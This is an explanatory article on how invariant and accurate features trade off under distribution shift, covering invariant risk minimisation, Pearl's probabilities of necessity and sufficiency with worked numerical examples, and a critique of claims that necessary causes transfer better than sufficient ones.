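# Invariant features and accurate features under distribution shift: necessary causes, sufficient causes and what transfers

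## Features, environments and incomplete causes

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is used on. A tumour detector trained on slides from a few hospitals may do worse at another hospital, where the scanners and patients differ. Much of the research on this problem concerns which features, or properties of the input, a model should base its predictions on. The features that keep the same relation to the correct answer wherever the data come from are often not the ones that best predict the training data. A model can therefore be dependable across settings but mediocre in each of them, or excellent where it was trained but poor elsewhere.

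### Environments and shifts

A supervised model receives an input X (such as a photograph or a patient's record) and predicts a label Y (such as the animal in the photograph or the diagnosis). It first extracts a set of features from the input, called a representation, and then predicts the label from them. An environment, or domain, is a setting that produces data with its own distribution, such as a hospital or a style of picture.

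*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with real environments. One contains tissue slides from five hospitals, and another contains about 203,000 photographs from 323 camera traps, the automatic cameras that biologists use to record wildlife. In both, a model trains on data from some environments and then predicts in others, a task usually called domain generalisation. On all ten datasets, models from ordinary training did substantially worse under the shift than without it. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a large drop. They also describe shifts that reduced accuracy only slightly, such as a change of location in object recognition for self-driving cars.

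Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the example of having data from ten countries and wanting to predict in all the others. He frames the goal as minimizing the worst case, meaning the predictor's largest error over every environment, seen or unseen. Nobody can reach that goal without some limit on the environments that might occur. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that for any classifier there is a conceivable environment in which every label is the opposite of the prediction. Every method therefore has to assume that something stays fixed across environments.

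One common assumption is covariate shift, in which the frequencies of the inputs change but the label's probability given the input, P(Y | X), does not. A clinic that begins to see older patients faces covariate shift if the risk at each age has not changed. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) changes while the inputs keep their frequencies. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of news articles, where the same article counts as local or world news depending on where the newspaper is.

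### Invariant features

Covariate shift requires the whole input to keep its relation to the label. A weaker requirement is that some part of the input does. Write X_S for a feature or a set of features. X_S is invariant, or stable, if the label has the same probability given X_S in every environment considered:

P_e(Y | X_S = x) = P_e′(Y | X_S = x), for all environments e and e′ and all values x.

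A feature is unstable if the probability of the label given that feature changes between environments. Much of the literature calls such features "spurious". *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) states stability as a conditional independence, meaning that once the stable feature X_S is known, the environment gives no further information about the label.

This condition is defined only relative to a list of environments. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows that the set of invariant features shrinks as more environments have to share them, so a feature that is stable across three hospitals may be unstable at a fourth.

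Invariance also doesn't guarantee constant accuracy. Suppose that in every hospital, a high test result always means disease, while a low result means disease half the time. The test is invariant, but a hospital with a larger share of low results will have a higher error rate. *GRIT* (2025) states more generally that a predictor using only stable features is unaffected by changes in the unstable ones, but its error still changes when the frequencies of the stable features change.

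Invariant features also do not have to be causes. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model of skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. The direct causes of the disease form one invariant set. One group of symptoms depends on skin tone and is unstable. Another symptom may behave the same way in both populations. If it does, the causes and that symptom together form a second invariant set, which can predict better than the causes alone.

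### Training for invariance

The ordinary way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the data from all training environments and minimises the average error. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the weakness of ERM with pictures of cows and camels. Most cows in the training pictures stand on green pasture and most camels in desert, so a model can reach a low error by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Comparing environments can reveal that the background is an unstable feature. For example, 80% of the cows might stand on pasture in one country's pictures and 90% in another's, a difference that pooling the data hides.

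*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduces invariant causal prediction, which applies this clue to data with named variables. The method relies on the old observation that the distribution of Y given all of its direct causes stays the same whatever happens to the other variables, so long as nothing interferes with Y itself. For each subset of the variables, it tests whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in every environment. It then returns only the variables common to all the subsets that pass. With tests at the 5% level, every variable it returns is a direct cause, with probability at least 95%. This guarantee makes the method cautious. If the environments hardly differ, many subsets pass, and they may have no variable in common, in which case the method returns nothing.

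A photograph contains pixels rather than named variables, so invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, learns the features as well as the classifier. It looks for a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment, and prefers the one with the lowest error. Without the requirement of a shared optimal classifier, IRM reduces to ERM.

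A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows the size of the conflict between the two aims. A variable X₁ causes Y, and Y in turn causes X₂:

- X₁ is random with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both, so X₁ is invariant, but the mean squared error is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The best regression on both variables puts a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂, about 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and the mean squared error of this regression equals that weight. Adding X₂, the unstable feature, therefore cuts the error on the training data by a factor of 11 or more, so ERM will rely heavily on it. In an environment that fixes X₂ at a million, the ERM predictor is off by hundreds of thousands, while the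 predictor from X₁ is off only by the noise in Y.

The example also shows that invariance does not guarantee accuracy. The mean of Y is zero in every environment, so a predictor that uses no features and always predicts zero passes the invariance test but is nearly useless. According to Kostin and colleagues, plain ERM frequently outperforms invariance-based methods on realistic benchmarks because the available environments are typically not enough to identify the invariant features, and because those features may predict only weakly in the environment where the model is used.

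### Pointy ears and visible feet

One explanation for weak but invariant features draws on an older theory of incomplete causes, which epidemiologists use for diseases that need several factors at once. For example, the tuberculosis bacterium is a necessary but insufficient cause of tuberculosis, because the disease does not occur without it but also requires other factors. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* traces this idea to the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who analysed a cause as one indispensable part of a larger condition that is sufficient for the result. The other parts of that condition are complementary causes, which must be present for the named cause to have its effect.

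A sufficient but unnecessary cause always produces the outcome when present, but other causes can produce it too. In the epidemiological model, only a whole set of factors can be sufficient. *Sufficient component cause simulations* explains that a disease usually has several such sets, so no particular set is necessary.

*Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) applies these notions to the features of a classifier. Its example is a model that has to recognise cats among other animals, including foxes.

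- Pointy ears are necessary but insufficient. An animal without them is not a cat, but a fox has them too. A model that relies on ears alone will call foxes cats.
- Visible cat feet are sufficient but unnecessary. They settle the matter when they are in the picture, but many pictures of cats show no feet. If every cat in the training data shows its feet, a model can rely on them without error there and then miss cats elsewhere.
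- A short mouth is both necessary and sufficient, at least when the only alternative is a fox. Every cat has one and no fox does.

Yang and colleagues conclude from this that a necessary but insufficient cause is invariant under distribution shift but may lack accuracy, while a sufficient but unnecessary cause tends to fit particular data well but may not carry over to a new environment. They argue that models should therefore use features that are both necessary and sufficient, and they measure how close a feature comes to this standard with the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), a quantity from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (2024) later applies the same three-way division to models of graph-structured data, with "house" and "grid" shapes in place of cats and foxes.

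The claim is plausible, but the cat example does not establish it, because it holds ears and feet to different standards. Every cat has both. Feet count as unnecessary only because photographs crop them out, but a photograph can hide the ears as well.

The word "invariant" also raises a difficulty. Yang and colleagues define it by the equation given earlier, equal probability of the label given the feature, and present all three kinds of feature as subdivisions of the invariant ones. On that definition, visible feet should be as invariant as pointy ears. Yet Yang and colleagues also write that pointy ears are "not a stable feature to predict cats", since foxes share them. The claim that necessity goes with invariance, and sufficiency with a good fit that fails to transfer, therefore needs testing. Earlier work gives reason to doubt it. Peters and colleagues guarantee invariance for the complete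 set of direct causes, but warn that it may fail for an incomplete set. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) adds that a shift in the unobserved causes can break the invariance of the observed ones, even though the mechanism that produces the outcome has not changed.

### Two conflicts

Discussions of invariance and accuracy often confuse two conflicts. One is between causal features that are each incomplete. A cat's ears and feet, for example, are both causal features, but each lacks information that the other may provide. A model can in principle use them together, or find a single feature, such as the short mouth, that can replace both.

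The other conflict is between stable features and unstable but informative ones. The standard illustration is a set of coloured handwritten digits, which a model must sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a digit's shape gives the right answer 75% of the time in every environment. The digits are coloured red or green so that colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, but the link between colour and label changes between environments. Simply adding the missing feature does not help here, because colour improves the predictions where its relation to the label holds and makes them much worse where the relation reverses.

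This second kind of conflict can arise only when the invariant features omit some of the input's information about the label. Ahuja and colleagues call invariant features fully informative if, given those features, the label is independent of the rest of the input in every environment, and partially informative if the rest of the input still carries information about the label in at least one environment. When the features are fully informative, the best prediction from them is the same as the best prediction from the whole input, so a model can ignore colour or background without losing any attainable accuracy.

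The coloured digits come in a noisy version, with flipped labels, and a clean version, without them. In the noisy version, colour follows the flipped label, so it carries information about the label that shape lacks. In the clean version, shape determines the label. In earlier experiments that Ahuja and colleagues cite, IRM generalised much better than ERM on the noisy version but no better on the clean one, where both failed.

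Models can fail on the clean version even though accuracy and invariance do not conflict there, because the invariant features fully determine the label. Ahuja and colleagues explain this failure with an example in which the label equals one binary feature and a second, unstable feature usually agrees with it. Any classifier that gives the true feature more weight than the unstable one makes no errors in training and passes IRM's test, so neither criterion ensures that a model learns only the true feature. The predictions of these classifiers differ only when the unstable feature takes values that never occurred in training.

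Researchers disagree about which condition is typical. Ahuja and colleagues hold that most datasets with human labels are fully informative, because people label a cow by its shape and look at the background only when the animal is blurred. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) assume that for medical scans, the raw image adds information about the label that the stable features lack in every environment. The conflict between ears and feet can occur under either condition, because even when the invariant features are fully informative together, a model that has learned only the ears has only some of them.

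## Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

Few real features are strictly necessary or strictly sufficient, so measures of necessity and sufficiency have to allow for degrees. Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* (1999) defines such measures by the proportion of cases in which the outcome would have been different if the cause had been different.

Take a feature C that is either present (C = 1) or absent (C = 0), and a label Y that is 1 for a cat and 0 for any other animal. Write Y₁ for the label a case would have if someone made the feature present, and Y₀ for the label it would have if someone removed the feature. Nobody can observe both for the same case, so at least one of them is counterfactual. Pearl defines three quantities:

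- The probability of necessity, PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | C = 1, Y = 1). Among cases with both the feature and the label, this is the share that would lose the label if they lost the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency, PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | C = 0, Y = 0). Among cases with neither, this is the share that would gain the label if they gained the feature.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS = P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0). Among all cases, this is the share in which the label would follow the feature both ways.

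PN and PS can be very different for the same cause. Pearl gives figures for leukaemia deaths among children in southern Utah with high or low exposure to fallout from nuclear tests. Of 69,160 children with high exposure, 30 died, compared with 16 of 59,026 with low exposure. Under assumptions explained below, PN is about 0.375, so more than a third of the highly exposed children who died would have lived if their exposure had been low. PS is about 0.00016, so high exposure would have killed hardly any of the children who had low exposure and survived.

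PN is low when other causes often produce the same outcome, and PS is low when the cause needs complementary causes that are often missing. Pearl proves that adding an independent alternative cause leaves PS unchanged, and that adding an independent factor that can block the outcome leaves PN unchanged.

For a two-valued cause, PNS is a weighted sum of the other two quantities:

PNS = PN × P(C = 1, Y = 1) + PS × P(C = 0, Y = 0).

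A case is responsive if Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0. A responsive case has the label exactly when it has the feature, so it has either both or neither. PN is the proportion of cases with both that are responsive, and PS is the proportion of cases with neither that are responsive. Multiplying each proportion by its group's share of all cases and adding the results gives the overall proportion of responsive cases.

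### Estimating PNS from data

Since the definitions involve labels that nobody observes, estimating them takes assumptions. Every case has one of four possible pairs of labels:

- responsive: Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0
- contrary: Y₁ = 0 and Y₀ = 1
- always positive: Y₁ = Y₀ = 1
- always negative: Y₁ = Y₀ = 0

If someone gave every case the feature, the positive labels would come from the responsive and the always positive cases. If someone removed the feature everywhere, they would come from the contrary and the always positive cases. The always positive cases cancel in the difference:

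P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1) = P(responsive) − P(contrary).

Monotonicity is the assumption that there are no contrary cases, so that adding the feature never removes the label. The difference is then exactly PNS. It still refers to what would happen under an intervention, however. Exogeneity is the assumption that intervening and observing give the same probabilities, so that P(Y₁ = 1) = P(Y = 1 | C = 1) and P(Y₀ = 1) = P(Y = 1 | C = 0). Call these two observable probabilities p₁ and p₀. Under both assumptions,

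PNS = p₁ − p₀, PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

The formulas for PN and PS also require responsive cases to be equally common with and without the feature. Tian and Pearl (2000) prove that this follows from exogeneity and monotonicity together.

Without monotonicity, even a perfect experiment may not determine PNS, as Pearl's example of a fair coin shows. A gambler wins half the time whether betting on heads or tails, so p₁ − p₀ = 0. Yet switching the bet would always have changed whether the gambler won, and PNS for betting on heads is 0.5. If a bookmaker ignored the bets and paid out at random at the same rate, the experiment would give the same results, but PNS would be 0.

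Exogeneity fails in another of Pearl's examples, in which two accurate riflemen shoot a prisoner only if the court orders an execution, which it does with probability 0.5. The prisoner dies whenever rifleman A shoots and lives whenever A does not, so p₁ − p₀ = 1. But after an order, the other rifleman would have killed the prisoner even if A had not shot, so PN = 0. Without an order, a shot from A would have killed the prisoner, so PS = 1. A's shot would therefore make a difference only when there is no order, so PNS is 0.5.

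Unstable features pose the same problem. Suppose that 90% of photographs with grass show a dog, but only 20% of those without grass do. Then p₁ − p₀ is 0.7, but painting grass into a photograph does not put a dog there, so the true PNS is 0. The difference measures only how well the feature predicts the label in the observed data. It has a causal interpretation only under exogeneity, which is doubtful for any feature that tends to appear together with the real cause.

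Experimental data can take the place of exogeneity. Under monotonicity, Pearl shows that

PN = [P(Y = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1)] / P(C = 1, Y = 1),

PS = [P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y = 1)] / P(C = 0, Y = 0),

even if some third factor influences both cause and outcome. He applies the first formula to an invented lawsuit over a patient who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users die and 28 of 1,000 non-users. The trial alone suggests a PN of (0.016 − 0.014) / 0.016 = 0.125. The combined data give (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1, which means that every user who died would have lived without the drug. The explanation is that terminally ill patients avoid the drug when they have a choice, so the users who died were not going to die anyway.

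### Bounds without monotonicity

If exogeneity holds but monotonicity may not, the data confine PNS to a range. Tian and Pearl give it as

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

The lower limit is the value under monotonicity, or zero if that value is negative. The upper limit is the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀. Responsive cases have the label when the feature is present, so their share cannot exceed p₁, and they lack it when the feature is absent, so their share cannot exceed 1 − p₀. Dividing both limits by p₁ gives the bounds for PN, and dividing them by 1 − p₀ gives the bounds for PS. The bounds are sharp, meaning that for every value in the range, some causal model with that value fits the data exactly. For the coin, the share of responsive cases can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, a range that includes both the honest bet and the random bookmaker.

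A feature with p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.3 has a PNS between 0.6 and 0.7. In general, when p₁ is at least p₀, the width of the range is the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. The width is zero if p₁ = 1 (the feature is perfectly sufficient) or p₀ = 0 (it is perfectly necessary). Neither case requires assuming monotonicity, because there can be no cases where the outcome would occur without the feature but not with it.

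### The cat features in numbers

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues assign probabilities to their two incomplete cat features. In each example, half the images show the feature. Every image with visible feet is of a cat, and so are half of the images without visible feet. Half of the images with pointy ears are of cats, and none of the images without pointy ears are. The table adds the short mouth for comparison.

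| Feature | P(cat given feature), p₁ | P(cat given no feature), p₀ | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible feet | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pointy ears | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Short mouth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weighted sum confirms that PNS is 0.5 in both examples. In the feet example, 50% of the images are cats with visible feet and 25% are other animals without them, so PNS = 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25 = 0.5. In the ears example, 25% are cats with pointy ears and 50% are other animals without them, so PNS = 1 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

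The feet and the ears are incomplete for opposite reasons. If we start from the short mouth and add an independent alternative cause that makes the label positive half the time, we get the row for feet. If we instead add a complementary cause that is present only half the time, we get the row for ears.

PNS is thus the same for the two incomplete features. Maximising it selects the short mouth over either, but does not favour ears over feet. Accuracy is also the same, because the best guess from either feature alone is right for 75% of the images. A model could do as well by always guessing the more common label, since three quarters of the images in the feet example are cats and three quarters of those in the ears example are not. PNS can be positive for a feature that changes the probability of the label even if it never changes the best guess.

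The tie also reflects a symmetry in the definitions. If pointy ears are necessary for the label "cat", their absence is sufficient for the label "not a cat", and the probability is the same. Whether a feature counts as necessary or sufficient depends on which class one treats as positive, so a rule that linked stability to necessity alone would imply opposite things about the same feature.

### Features with more than two values

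When a feature has more than two values, PN, PS and PNS depend on which two values one compares. Yang and colleagues use eye size as an example, with small, medium and large eyes equally common. The probability of a cat is 0 for small eyes, 0.5 for medium and 1 for large.

Assuming exogeneity, the step from medium to large eyes has a PN of 0.5, because all animals with large eyes are cats and half of them would not be cats if their eyes were medium. Its PS is 1, because every medium-eyed animal that is not a cat would be one if its eyes were large. Its PNS is 0.5, because half of all animals would be cats with large eyes but not with medium eyes. For the step from small to large, all three equal 1.

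The appendix of Yang and colleagues gives different figures, which were still in the May 2024 version. For the step from medium to large it gives PN = 0 and PS = 3, and for the step from small to large it gives 1.5 for both. A probability cannot exceed 1, and these do because the two-valued formulas were applied to a feature with three values. For the step from medium to large, the numerator of PS, P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y = 1), is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It counts every animal that would become a cat if all eyes were large, including the third of animals with small eyes. The denominator counts only the medium-eyed animals that are not cats, which are one sixth of the total, and 0.5 divided by 1/6 is 3. Without the small-eyed animals, the numerator is also 1/6 and PS is 1.

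The appendix still arrives at the correct PNS values, 0.5 and 1, because the errors cancel in the weighted sum. However, that sum is valid only when the feature has two values. With the correct PN and PS, it gives 0.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/6 = 1/3 for the step from medium to large, because it leaves out the small-eyed animals, half of which would respond to that step. Yang and colleagues conclude that a feature with several values should be judged by its worst comparison, and they build this into their training objective.

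*Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) derives closed-form bounds for causes and outcomes with any number of values. Earlier bounds were recursive and not tight. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves that the closed-form bounds are sharp in every dimension.

### Whether a feature can cause a label

All these definitions assume that changing a feature could change the label. But an animal's species determines its ear shape, not the other way around. Cropping a cat's ears does not change its species, so if the label names the species, Y₁ and Y₀ are the same for every animal, and PN, PS and PNS are all zero.

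Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, consider a common type of dataset, in which annotators look at each image and then write down a label. The label records what the annotator perceives, so the pixels cause the label, and no outside factor influences both. We can then meaningfully ask what the annotator would have written if the picture had shown no pointy ears.

This answer suits most collections of labelled photographs, but not labels produced in other ways. A biopsy result, for example, does not depend on how a scan looks. In Kostin and colleagues' skin-cancer model, the disease causes the symptoms. Yang and colleagues leave for future work the cases where the label causes the features.

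The answer also makes necessity depend on the collection of images. Wang and Jordan give the example of a dog's face. If most of the dog pictures without a visible face show a dog looking away, annotators still write "dog", so the face is not necessary. If every dog picture shows the face, the face is necessary. Likewise, pointy ears are necessary for the cat only if the images include no cats with hidden ears. This removes the double standard in the cat example, but necessity then depends partly on how people took and selected the photographs.

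### Applying the probabilities to learned features

Wang and Jordan use the probability of sufficiency (PS) to measure whether a representation is non-spurious. Adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog changes the label, while adding grass does not, so the face has a high PS and grass has a low PS. They use the probability of necessity (PN) to measure whether a representation is efficient, meaning that it contains nothing redundant. The combined feature "dog's face and four legs" is inefficient because erasing one leg removes the combination but leaves the label unchanged. A representation must be both non-spurious and efficient to have a high probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS).

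Wang and Jordan expect sufficiency to keep a representation informative on new data, whereas Yang and colleagues link invariance to necessity.

An intervention on a learned feature needs its own definition because there are many ways to make the same change. For example, one can remove a dog's face from an image by erasing the dog or by turning its head. Wang and Jordan average over all images that lack the feature, while holding fixed the unobserved common cause of the pixels, such as the overall design of the picture. They prove that PNS is at least the difference between the label's probability when the feature is set to its actual value and its probability when the feature is set to other values. Under monotonicity, PNS equals this difference.

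Computing this lower bound from ordinary data is harder, because neighbouring pixels are so strongly correlated that real images cover only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Outside that part the data contain no information about the label, and many different functions fit equally well. Wang and Jordan prove that the bound is computable from a single dataset, without several environments, under three conditions:

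- The image itself reveals the common cause of its pixels.
- Given that common cause, the pixels on which the feature depends can still take all their values.
- The data cover every combination of values of those pixels.

The resulting algorithm, CAUSAL-REP, first fits a statistical model to infer the common cause of each image. It then searches for features with a high lower bound on PNS, scoring each feature with the others held fixed so that redundant ones score low. A penalty discourages features that the common cause already predicts. Wang and Jordan acknowledge that the algorithm therefore misses good features that also explain why many pixels vary together, and that if a genuine and a spurious feature always occur together, it excludes both.

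In a simulation, one binary feature determined the label except for random flips in 20% of cases, and a second feature was only correlated with the first. With the first feature held fixed, the estimated PNS correctly identified the second as spurious. Without that adjustment, the second feature's scores rose as its correlation with the first increased. Wang and Jordan interpret this as a sign that the second feature had become a better substitute, but it is also the same failure of exogeneity as in the grass example, where a feature scores highly because it occurs alongside the real cause.

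Their tests on images used training data in which a misleading feature was strongly correlated with the label. On a version of the coloured digits, CAUSAL-REP stayed close to the highest attainable accuracy, while the accuracy of an ordinary neural network fell quickly. Results were weaker on photographs of celebrities. In five of the seven tasks, the correlation reversed between training and test, and CAUSAL-REP was right 52% to 59% of the time, only one to three percentage points more than the ordinary network. Its advantage was 16 and 23 points in the other two tasks, where the misleading feature was whether the person was male and its correlation with the label almost disappeared in the test. However, in three of the seven tasks, including these two, a simpler representation learned without labels did better than CAUSAL-REP.

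Wang and Jordan also tested the method on text. In one experiment they inserted the words "as", "also", "am" and "an" into favourable reviews in the training data. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, ranked these words as its most informative, while CAUSAL-REP picked words more relevant to the rating. Another experiment used three existing review datasets, each with an ordinary test set and one that penalises reliance on spurious words. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

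| Reviews | Ordinary test, logistic regression | Ordinary test, CAUSAL-REP | Spurious words misleading, logistic regression | Spurious words misleading, CAUSAL-REP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-L | 66.9% | 64.5% | 59.1% | 64.2% |
| IMDB-S | 83.6% | 68.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% |
| Kindle | 85.0% | 61.8% | 46.8% | 57.2% |

CAUSAL-REP was more consistent across the two kinds of test, but mainly because it did much worse on the ordinary one. On the Kindle reviews, it gained 10 points on the test where the spurious words were misleading and lost 23 on the ordinary test. For these reviews, selecting features by their estimated PNS did not remove the conflict between stability and accuracy.

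## What theory says about which features transfer

A small model is enough to test the claim of Yang and colleagues that necessary causes are stable under a shift while sufficient causes fit the training data and then fail elsewhere. It contains a feature C, a complementary cause U and an alternative cause V. Each is either present or absent, they occur independently of one another, and together they determine the label:

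Y = (C and U) or V.

The feature produces the label only when U is present, while V produces it on its own. The analysis of shifts below is an original, unpublished derivation, although Cinelli and Pearl (2020) use the same model for a related purpose in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*.

Write q, u and v for the frequencies of C, U and V. A case with the feature lacks the label only if U and V are both absent, which has probability (1 − u)(1 − v). A case without the feature has the label only if V is present. Therefore

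p₁ = P(Y | C) = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − v) = u + v − uv,

p₀ = P(Y | no C) = v.

The responsive cases, where the label is present exactly when the feature is, are those with U but without V, so PNS = u(1 − v). A case with neither the feature nor the label must lack V, and adding the feature produces the label if U is present, so PS = u. Dividing PNS by p₁ gives PN = u(1 − v) / (u + v − uv).

If v = 0, there is no alternative cause, so PN is 1 and the feature is necessary, but it is insufficient if u is below 1. If u = 1, the complementary cause is always present, so the feature is sufficient, but it is unnecessary if v is above 0. In Yang and colleagues' figures, pointy ears are an example of the first case (u = 0.5, v = 0) and visible feet are an example of the second (u = 1, v = 0.5).

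### When the feature becomes rarer

If only q differs between environments (covariate shift), p₁ and p₀ stay the same, so C is invariant, but the accuracy of a rule that uses C can still change. If u = 1 and v = 0.4, the rule "predict Y when C is present, and no Y otherwise" is always right when C is present and right 60% of the time when it is absent. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 where 90% of cases have C, and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 where 10% do.

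The relation between feature and label is the same in both environments, and no other rule based on C alone would do better in either. Accuracy falls because hard cases are more common in the second environment. PNS is 0.6 in both, so it does not reflect the drop. Compared with a constant guess, the feature is more useful in the second environment. In the first, 94% of cases have the label, so always predicting Y would be right 94% of the time and the feature adds two percentage points. In the second, 46% have the label, so always predicting its absence would be right 54% of the time and the feature adds ten points.

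Yang and colleagues' own theory allows for such a loss. They prove an upper limit on how bad their training objective can get in a new environment. Even when the features are invariant, this limit grows with the largest ratio of an input's probability in the new environment to its probability in training. In the example above, cases without the feature become nine times as common, and the error rate rises ninefold, from 4% to 36%.

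A necessary but insufficient cause leads to the same loss of accuracy when it becomes more common. With v = 0 and u = 0.6, the rule makes errors only when the feature is present, so its accuracy falls from 0.96 to 0.64 as the feature's frequency rises from 10% to 90%.

### When the other causes change

A change in u or v alters the relation between the feature and the label. Bühlmann states that for direct causes to be invariant, the equation that produces Y must stay the same, and the unobserved influences on Y must keep the same distribution and remain independent of those causes. When a model's only input is C, the unobserved influences are U and V, so a shift in either can break the invariance of C.

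If C is a necessary but insufficient cause of Y, a change in u alters p₁ but leaves p₀ at zero. The absence of C still rules out Y, but the presence of C becomes a more or less reliable sign of Y. Consider a rule that predicts Y when C is present and no Y when C is absent. If half of all cases have C and u falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the rule's accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.70.

For a sufficient but unnecessary cause, a change in v alters p₀ but leaves p₁ at 1. Inferring Y from C remains certain, but inferring the absence of Y from the absence of C becomes less reliable as v rises. If half of all cases have the feature and v rises from 0.1 to 0.6, accuracy again falls from 0.95 to 0.70.

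The table adds the cases in which the shift removes the very property that made the cause necessary or sufficient.

| What changes | Necessary but insufficient cause (v = 0 in training) | Sufficient but unnecessary cause (u = 1 in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the feature (q) | Both halves of the rule stay as reliable as before | Both halves of the rule stay as reliable as before |
| Frequency of the complementary cause (u) | "No C, so no Y" stays certain; "C, so Y" changes | "C, so Y" is no longer certain; "no C, so no Y" stays as reliable as before |
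| Frequency of the alternative cause (v) | "No C, so no Y" is no longer certain; "C, so Y" becomes more reliable | "C, so Y" stays certain; "no C, so no Y" changes |

Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that relies on cat feet. In the training data, every cat shows its feet and v is zero. Elsewhere v is positive, so the feet are not invariant across the two environments.

Ears can fail in a similar way. If cats are the only animals with pointy ears in the training data, then u = 1, and a model can rely on ears without error until it is given photographs of foxes. Which feature transfers better depends on the new photographs. A model that relies on feet would do worse on close-up portraits, while one that relies on ears would do worse on photographs from a forest full of foxes.

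A change in the share of cats affects both features. In Yang and colleagues' example for ears, a quarter of the images are of cats and a third of the others show pointy ears, so half of the images with pointy ears are of cats. If cats made up half of the images and nothing else changed, that proportion would rise to 75%. In their example for feet, three quarters of the images are of cats and a third of the cats hide their feet, so half of the images without visible feet are of cats. If cats made up half of the images, that proportion would fall to 25%.

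### Renaming the classes

The two kinds of cause mirror each other because swapping the names of the classes turns one into the other. If C is sufficient but unnecessary, then Y = C or V. The label is absent exactly when both causes are absent:

not Y = (not C) and (not V).

The absence of the feature is thus a necessary but insufficient cause of the absence of the label. Its complementary cause is the absence of V, which has frequency 1 − v. Conversely, the absence of a necessary cause such as pointy ears is a sufficient but unnecessary cause of the absence of the label, because if Y = C and U, then not Y = (not C) or (not U).

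Renaming the classes doesn't change a classifier's predictions or errors. It doesn't affect invariance either, because P(not Y | C) is 1 − P(Y | C). For example, the fall in accuracy from 0.96 to 0.64 can be described equally well as a failure of a sufficient cause of Y or of a necessary cause of not Y.

The definitions alone therefore do not imply that necessary causes transfer and sufficient ones do not. Any such asymmetry depends on which shifts one expects. The presence of a sufficient feature reliably predicts the outcome if environments differ mainly in the alternative causes, while the absence of a necessary feature reliably predicts that the outcome will not occur if they differ mainly in the complementary causes.

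There may be good reasons to expect one shift more than the other, but they do not clearly favour Yang and colleagues' claim. "Not a cat" covers an open-ended variety of animals, so a new environment may well include unfamiliar ones with pointy ears, which would make the necessary feature less reliable. It may also include cats seen from unfamiliar angles, which would make the sufficient feature less reliable.

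### Carrying PS and PN to another population

Epidemiologists face the same symmetry when they apply the results of a trial to different patients. Two common measures of a treatment's effect are the risk ratio, p₁ / p₀, and the survival ratio, (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀). Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, point out that swapping the outcome labels turns one ratio into the other. Under exogeneity and monotonicity, PN equals 1 minus the inverse of the risk ratio, and PS equals 1 minus the survival ratio, so asking which ratio stays constant between populations is the same as asking whether PN or PS does.

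In 1958 the statistician Mindel Sheps proposed a way to choose which ratio to use when measuring a treatment's effect. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) uses causal models to show that the ratio she preferred is stable between groups of patients under certain biological conditions, so the choice of ratio depends on how the treatment works.

Cinelli and Pearl derive such a result from the model with U and V. In their imaginary trial in Los Angeles, 17.5% of people assigned to play Russian roulette die, as do 1% of those who do not play. In New York, where nobody plays, 5% die. They ask what share of New Yorkers would die if everyone played.

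In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) use the term transportability for the problem of whether a causal effect found in an experiment can be transferred to a population that can only be observed. They represent the problem with a selection diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes marking the mechanisms that may differ between the populations. We can't determine from a diagram containing only playing and death whether the effect transfers, because the causes of death evidently differ between the cities.

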